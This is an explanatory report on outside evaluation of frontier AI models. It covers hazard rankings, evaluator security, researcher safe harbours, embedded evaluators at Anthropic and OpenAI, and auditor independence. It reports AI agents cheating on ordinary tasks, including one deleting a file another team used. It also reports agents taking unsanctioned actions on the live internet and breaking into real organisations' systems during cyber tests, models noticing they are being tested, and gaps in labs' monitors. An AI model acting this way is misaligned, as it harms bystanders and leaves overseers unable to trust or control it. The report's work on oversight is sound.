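Public access also makes it easier to compare companies, because evaluators can give every released model the same test. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It contains reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, and covers risks from biological weapons to bias. One test gives agents ordinary tasks in which they have opportunities to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios, and that one agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8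 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

A ranking doesn't show whether the best model is safe enough. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological misuse, 2.9 per cent of attempts to get around them succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 77 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 96 per cent chance against the second. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may fail every time, but persistence greatly narrows the relative difference between the two models.

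Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. Worrying results could bring it customers, and if those customers include developers it ranks, it has a reason to be gentle with them. The tracker also lists a result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to score its own product.

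Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and uses outside attackers as well as its own staff. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open competition with $300,000 in prize money. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8 per cent succeeded. Participants did all this testing without seeing inside the models, but it could not reveal what a developer is running internally.

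### Leaks, theft and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit access. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators might be able to work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities. If their notes on how to defeat a filter leaked, attackers could use them. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry one company's ideas to another without meaning to.

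Giving evaluators access also takes up the developer's time, because its staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. If the evaluators start 20 business days before the release, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators test a version customers never use.

Casper and colleagues reply that the developer can keep the weights on its own servers. Auditors could send the company their analysis programs and get back the results, or work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The comparison is fair for trade secrets, but each auditor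 is still one more person the company has to trust.

Evaluators have to work hard to protect what they learn. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone else at METR knows it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. In its policy, METR warns staff not to put sensitive details in the names of calendar events, which may appear on a screen outside the meeting room. It also warns them not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model, because a listener could use such answers to work out which models it does have. Secrecy also weakens the science, since fewer colleagues can check the results.

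Even with these precautions, METR (2026) had two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a credential for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR these credits for free. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left unpublished test data exposed, including some from sensitive models, until an independent researcher reported the flaw.

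METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, but it calls both near-misses. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. A small university team could hardly do the same, so strict security requirements may limit deep access to a few organisations.

### When a test reaches other people's systems

Removing safeguards also creates a risk that the model will do harm during the test itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that the British institute ran in July, in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos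 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic found more serious cases when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. Its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). All three incidents involved a test environment provided by Irregular, an outside evaluator, in which the models were not supposed to have internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, but says it is approaching the repairs as if it were responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during another of Irregular's tests. Irregular says it has fixed the problems, notified the affected parties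 and added safeguards (*Addressing Recent Incidents*).

As these cases show, OpenAI can give an evaluator permission to attack its own model but not a stranger's website. The developer and the evaluator therefore have to agree in advance on who checks the network, who monitors the test and who can stop it.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during the company's own testing, so the incidents are not a good argument for keeping such tests in-house. They may still make access harder to get. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and AISI will now require a specific justification before it connects a test to the internet. Stricter rules would protect bystanders, but a model that can't download ordinary tools may look less capable in a test than it would be for a real attacker.

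### Researchers without an invitation

The researcher who found METR's flaw had no contract with METR, and METR paid a reward for the report. People who find faults in an AI company's models have often had less protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work needed to find safety flaws, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards.

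Longpre and colleagues knew of good-faith researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, and gave no warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they reviewed.

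Researchers may also fear a lawsuit. Two American laws allow companies to sue over unauthorised access to computers and over getting around technical protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

It is hard to know how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues drew partly on informal conversations with people already doing this work, so they could not count those who had given up or never started. They acknowledge that companies often enforced their rules loosely. But a researcher who needs the same account for several projects might avoid a risky test even if the chance of suspension is small.

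"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two promises to researchers. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any account suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, respect privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection.

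One objection to protecting researchers from lawsuits and account bans is that criminals could claim to be researchers. In a lawsuit, a court can check what the person did and whether they reported it. Bans are harder to get right, because a company that sees someone asking how to make a nerve agent has to decide immediately whether to block them, and a researcher's questions may look exactly like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse, but they acknowledge that this would achieve little if companies accepted only a few friendly partners.

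A company's promise also can't protect researchers from criminal prosecution, for example if they deliberately make a model produce illegal images, because only governments can offer that protection.

At the time of the review, several developers offered partial safe harbours. Meta's and Anthropic's covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and each company reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, but left the scope unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer that offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. Companies can change their terms at any time, so researchers have to check the current wording before they begin.

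Even a researcher with full protection has to decide whom to tell about a flaw. People who find a security hole in ordinary software usually report it privately to its maker, wait for a fix, and then publish. AI has no equally settled routine. At the 2024 workshop on outside evaluations, which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also summarised, Nicholas Carlini explained that a flaw in one company's model can affect every business that has built a product on it. He said nobody has established which of them a researcher should inform.

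At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a possible answer called coordinated flaw disclosure. It adapts the disclosure routine used in software security and adds longer model documentation, automated checks of reported flaws, and a process for settling disputes. Its scope would also change as people find new uses for a model.

Disputes are likely because people can disagree about whether an AI model's behaviour is a flaw. If a researcher reports that a chatbot gives shorter career advice to people with lower-caste surnames, the developer can't deny it for long, because anyone can repeat the test. But it might argue that the difference is too small to matter, or that the prompts were unrealistic. Under Ghosh's proposal, the researcher could then seek adjudication instead of having to drop the matter or go to the press.

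## Evaluators placed inside the developer

A researcher who finds a flaw in a public chatbot can show how the chatbot behaves, but not how the developer trained it or what employees do with stronger, unreleased models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators study training and internal use from inside the company. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who temporarily works on the developer's premises and systems. One with employee-like access can see and use roughly what the developer's own risk assessment staff can.

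### What tests of a finished model miss

Evaluators used to receive a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, for three reasons. A model already in use inside the company could start a rogue deployment or sabotage the training of its successor long before outsiders test it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on how staff respond to a monitor's alerts. Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

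The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the point about procedures. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring leaves out less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, but GovAI points out that the monitors that read the agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which the attack began. Outsiders could not have discovered this gap by testing a released model, and the published percentage would have reassured them. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to such tests.

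GovAI also reports that during one stage of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. If later training taught a model to stop writing such thoughts down, an evaluator who saw only the final version would have no sign of the change.

Anthropic has disclosed that a technical error led it to reward a model partly for the contents of its reasoning text in 8 per cent of training episodes. A model may respond to such rewards by writing reasoning that looks good, which would make the text less useful to monitors. Embedded evaluators could look for errors that a company has missed or would rather not disclose.

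The evidence that embedding evaluators works comes from small trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one, a bug that left some agents' work unmonitored, in less than 24 hours. METR described another as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote evaluator would probably have missed it.

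The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack had more serious limits, and it shows that evaluators working in a developer's office can still lack the evidence for a firm conclusion. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000.

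### The pledges of September 2026

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier AI company give a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any commitments about the pace of AI development, and said Anthropic would take it without waiting for its rivals.

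Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on 12 September. NPR reports that he did so after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field and Anthropic had announced its own plan. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which doesn't commit either company to anything specific. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on minimum conditions appeared the same month.

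Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, a federal regulator keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Gyges argues that METR can't do a comparable job, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

A company that volunteers for scrutiny can end it if it dislikes the findings, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Evaluators without legal powers can still be useful if the terms the company agrees to in advance let them see enough and tell the public what they found.

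### GovAI's seven questions

GovAI published its paper on embedded assessments on 21 September, before either company had announced its terms. The paper discusses seven questions that developers and evaluators should settle, and recommends an answer to each:

- **What do evaluators examine?** At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models.
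- **How do they gather information?** By using internal systems, talking to staff and reading documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work. If the developer refuses a request, it should give a reason.
- **How long do they stay?** Continuously, because the systems change all the time.
- **When do assessments happen?** Where a continuous presence isn't yet possible, at regular intervals and after serious incidents or major changes.
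- **What terms apply?** Written rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, which both sides accept before the work starts.
- **What do they publish?** Detailed reports at least quarterly, from which the developer can remove only narrowly defined sensitive information.
- **Who hears about serious problems?** A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body.

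GovAI chose the three areas in the first answer because the risks are urgent, evaluators can already study them, and outsiders have almost no other way to assess them. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover all important work by agents and recognise harmful behaviour, and whether alerts reach a reviewer in time. METR's report on its trial at Anthropic describes tests of the first two but not the third. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated how its summaries and human reviewers handle alerts.

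For security controls, evaluators would check what internal agents can reach, such as the internet or the model weights, and whether the barriers hold. For alignment, they would look for training that rewards bad behaviour, study how models behave in use, and judge whether today's methods will work on more capable models. GovAI suggests asking a company's own researchers whether they expect those methods to remain reliable for three, six and twelve months. Nobody can verify a forecast when it is made, but it would be revealing if the staff were less confident than the company is in public.

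GovAI argues that embedding evaluators can be more secure than remote testing because they can work on the company's devices, in its building, instead of using credentials that give access over the internet. The theft of METR's credential in March supports this argument. But embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their assessment.

A developer also takes a legal risk, because a court could order it to hand over the embedded evaluators' findings. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, only companies that invite scrutiny take this risk.

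An exit clause, which lets the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, could attract reluctant companies. GovAI discusses this option but concludes that developers should not be able to block findings. That seems right, since a company would have the most reason to use the clause when the findings were worst. GovAI also acknowledges that few organisations can do this work, and that those able to do it may have to take staff away from research and pre-release testing.

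### The agreements compared

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace.

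On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful results.

| Agreement | Scope | Access | Duration | Payment | Redaction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
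| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Six staff with employee-like access | Ongoing | None | Defined categories of sensitive information; no veto | – |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff; selected models, checkpoints, training and monitoring records; approved employees | Four months | – | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
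| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | OpenAI executives and a board committee |
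| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitors, is planned | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – | None | Confidential information | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Researchers inside OpenAI who analyse model internals | – | – | Confidential information | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

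An agreement may include a term marked with a dash. The entries for METR's payment reflect its general policy. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide it with access and computing credits.

The agreements differ most in how freely evaluators can follow an unexpected lead. METR's team at Anthropic has roughly the same tools as the company's own risk staff, so it should often be able to investigate one directly. At OpenAI, METR chooses its own priorities, but only within one training run and the agreed limits on access. If it found signs that a problem had begun in an earlier run, it would need OpenAI's permission to check that run.

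Transluce has a useful protection against undisclosed refusals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it can ask for more access during the six weeks, and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

The restriction on internal-only models is harder to justify. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but it can publish results only for released models. Evaluators moved inside developers largely because the public can't see how companies use their internal models. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so people with authority over OpenAI will know about any serious problem Transluce finds. The public may not know until the company releases the model, if it ever does.

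Anthropic's redaction right looks narrower as written. Amodei proposed that a developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding for being unfavourable. But almost anything about how a company trains its models could count as commercially sensitive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

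Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, since few teams can analyse what happens inside a model during training, but it does not show the public whether OpenAI's claims are true.

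### OpenAI's pilot and Altman's pledge

None of OpenAI's evaluators has the access that Altman described in September. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo considers the scope of its work too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

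That would be a small part of what Apollo set out to examine. Two of its four claims concern the model's behaviour inside the company and whether anyone would notice the model planning to undermine its developers. Evidence about one part of training can't settle either claim. EconoTimes also reports that researchers at Nightingale, the safety research group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

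Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, also objects to the rules on communication. She told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, a rule that does not apply to ordinary employees.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, and he thinks the company chose good evaluators. But he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of pledges by AI companies, and did not mention Altman's promise, which was stronger. This looks to him like a retreat from that promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to its fulfilment.

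OpenAI defends the limits by pointing to the lack of standards for such work. NPR also quotes Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, as saying that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

Starting with a limited scope gives a company time to find out which security rules work before it opens everything, and it gives evaluators a task they can finish. The pilots are also large compared with earlier work. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time for four months, they will put in about 100 weeks of work, compared with three weeks in METR's first trial at Anthropic. That trial covered only part of one monitoring system but still found real weaknesses.

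The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and it gave METR employee-like access about a month after Altman's pledge. Anthropic had already hosted METR in March and worked with it on several reviews, but OpenAI had experience too. It had hosted METR and Redwood Research in the summer and had been working with Apollo since before then.

A limited pilot is therefore a reasonable way to begin, but it does not fulfill the promise Altman made. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. If the terms of that assessment resemble the pilot's, it will be much harder to describe the limits as temporary.

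### What employees can safely say

The rules on conversations matter because staff know things that aren't written down. An engineer may know, for example, that a written safety procedure is so slow that everyone ignores it. GovAI notes that employees may tell an on-site reviewer about concerns they have not raised with management. It also warns that employees may censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see.

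OpenAI's employees had a recent reason to be careful. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

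A week later the researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, says the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and act in ways that were previously "an integral part of working at OpenAI". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that they accused the company of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI.

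OpenAI rejected this the next day. It said that it had investigated, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share. Both sides may also be sincere, because a researcher may see helping an outside evaluator understand an incident as part of the job, while the company's lawyers may see it as a leak.

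Koch (2026), writing on behalf of a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. But OpenAI has to be able to enforce confidentiality, because no company would admit evaluators if every employee could decide alone which secrets to give them. Whichever side is right, employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible.

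Apollo's agreement, which the two organisations announced six weeks later, deals with part of this problem. Employees on the approved list know that OpenAI has authorised them to talk. The list may discourage everybody else from talking, because it implies that they need permission.

Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a team skipped a safety check. The engineer may be mistaken, and the rule keeps such mistakes out of the report. If the claim is true, Apollo may be able to prove it from a log. If there is no log and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say publicly that the company declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

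The request for confirmation is the weak point because it can expose the employee who talked. If only four people knew about the skipped check, managers would know from Apollo's question that one of them had talked. Evaluators can reduce this risk by searching for written evidence first and by asking about several matters at once, but they can't remove it. The company could do more by stating in writing which subjects employees may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish honest answers within those limits.

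GovAI recommends that agreements preserve whistleblowing rights and protect individual evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own organisation. The developer's employees need at least as much protection, because they still work there after the evaluators leave.

### Mostly loss of control

All four of OpenAI's agreements concern whether models behave as their developers intend and whether anyone would notice if they didn't. GovAI's three areas have the same focus, though GovAI also lists the security of model weights and compliance with commitments on the pace of development as possible later subjects. Most of the harms that a broad evaluation strategy would cover, including bias and harm to users in a mental health crisis, are outside the scope of OpenAI's agreements.

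Loss of control is a reasonable place to start, because outsiders cannot study a company's internal agents without its help. Evaluators of other harms would also benefit from working inside the company. They could find out whether a team chose a new filter knowing that it refused more dialect speakers, or what the company had learned from conversations with suicidal users but decided not to act on.

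Anthropic's list of evaluators is somewhat broader. Besides METR and the consulting firm Accenture, it includes SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity. GovAI lists SecureBio among the groups that have tested versions of models without the usual safeguards. These tests help show what a malicious person could do with a model, whereas METR's work on loss of control mainly concerns what a model might do by itself. A company that controls its own agents very well could still sell a product that helps someone make a biological weapon.

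But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR. Some secrecy about biological risks is justified, but it means outsiders will probably learn less about them than about loss of control.

Anthropic is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Expertise matters especially for harms not yet assigned to an embedded team. Six specialists in loss of control could read every document at Anthropic and still not recognise from a table of refusal rates that a filter was treating speakers of one dialect unfairly.

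## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator with the right expertise and full access may still write a gentle report if it depends on the developer it is judging. Money is the most obvious form of dependence, but it isn't the only one:

- Financial independence means that the evaluator's income doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. Fees, shares in the company and free services can all weaken it.
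- Organisational independence means that the developer doesn't own the evaluator, sit on its board or direct its staff.
- Editorial independence means that the evaluator chooses its methods and writes its own conclusions.
- Social independence means that the people doing the work aren't judging friends, partners, recent colleagues or someone they hope will hire them.
- Independence of access means that the developer can't shut the evaluator out because it disliked the last report.

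An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. METR (2026) took no payment for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. A government institute that a developer neither funds nor manages may still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

### Why payment by the audited company distorts results

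Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and the evaluator expects the work to last five years. If a harsh first report raises the risk of losing the remaining four years of work by 40 percentage points, it costs the evaluator $1.6 million on average. Few evaluators would falsify a result for that. But an audit involves many judgment calls, such as whether to count a doubtful failure or run one more test, and the money gives the evaluator a reason to settle each of them in the client's favour.

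Payment by developers can distort results even if no evaluator changes its findings to please a client. Honest evaluators will differ in how strict they are. If developers keep rehiring the lenient ones, those firms will grow and gain experience while the strict ones run out of work.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the best-known example of a conflict of interest in accounting. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it, and ignored signs of fraud. One scandal can't show how often such conflicts compromise audits, because audits that go well get little publicity.

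A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

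1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors partly for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues found that the true figure was 59 per cent. The false readings tended to be just below the limit.

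Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The second result matters more for the public, because accurate reporting doesn't reduce pollution by itself.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator is in much the same position as a plant under the old Gujarat system, and there is no obvious reason why AI specialists should resist that incentive better than pollution auditors did. The experiment is therefore a strong argument for having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator. It doesn't show which of the changes had the largest effect, because the plants in the new system got all of them together.

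Re-checking audits would be harder in AI because some findings depend on judgment. A second technician can measure particulate matter from the same chimney and compare it with a numerical limit. A second evaluator could similarly repeat a test of how often a filter refuses requests in a dialect. But two teams could honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. If only two organisations can judge whether a model is scheming, choosing between them at random changes little, since a developer could still learn to please both. Outsiders may get suspicious when hundreds of readings fall just below a limit, but a handful of AI companies produce too few results for such a cluster to stand out.

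Of the Gujarat results, the drop in pollution may carry over least to AI audits. Gujarat's regulator received the audit reports and could punish plants for breaking the pollution limit, so plants had reason to fear a truthful report. A developer that volunteers for an audit may face nothing worse than bad publicity if the report is unfavorable.

The Gujarat experiment also provides little evidence about evaluators who work for free. METR has no fee to lose if it annoys Anthropic, but it could lose the access it needs to do its work. That risk may create a similar pressure, but nobody has measured it in a similar experiment.

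### AEF-1 and the open letter

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for third-party evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts relevant to each evaluation.

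AEF-1 also covers access, freedom of analysis, transparency and sensitive information. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, helped to write the standard and has published an account of how it meets each part:

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio says it does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for versions close to the released product, and for versions without filters or safety training; reports what it got and whether that was enough | The developer can refuse |
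| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks a company to cover costs; never accepts funding that depends on results; discloses whether it received funding | The company decides whether to work with it again |
| Freedom of analysis | Chooses its methods and writes its own public reports; shows them to the developer first, to identify confidential business information | The two may disagree about what is confidential |
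| Transparency | Reports its tests, settings, results and length of access | Some tests stay private, so outsiders can't repeat them |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property; says whether this affects its conclusions | Readers can't check what it withheld |

SecureBio also says that developers have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. When disclosure is appropriate, it usually publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company can't quote a finding out of context.

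SecureBio takes some extra steps to protect its tests. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and compares a model's performance on them with its performance on the other tasks. If a model did much worse on the shared biology questions than on the hidden ones, the developer might have trained it to fail the shared ones. SecureBio also gives companies only overall scores for its private tests, so that they can't adjust a model to particular questions.

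These are SecureBio's descriptions of its own conduct, and outsiders can confirm only some of them. They can check whether a report discloses its funding, but not whether a scientist softened a sentence after a call from the developer.

The open letter of September 2026 concerns embedded evaluators and asks for more than AEF-1 does in several places. The AI Evaluator Forum sets out five minimum conditions:

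1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them, have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and don't make any reward depend on the findings.
2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company can redact only for limited reasons and a limited time.
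4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, including through the courts, and the funding gives evaluators confidence that they will keep it after a bad report.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The fourth condition applies most directly to the hypothetical $1 million contract. A promise not to pay for good results doesn't help much if the developer can decline to renew after bad ones. The letter doesn't say how to fund evaluators so that this can't happen.

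### Gaps in the checklist

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 creates an appearance of independence. He points out that its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

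When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, although one METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others, omitted that one contributor had recently worked at OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure as evidence of the job talks, which weakens the charge of concealment. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would read that as covering a job offer. But a checklist is most useful for evaluators who are careless or tempted, and they are the least likely to volunteer information that isn't specifically requested. The Forum could close this gap fairly easily by asking about the past four years and any current job discussions.

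Disclosure also leaves readers to decide how much a conflict matters. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the organisation received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies gave Transluce no money, and it has carried out no paid evaluations. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

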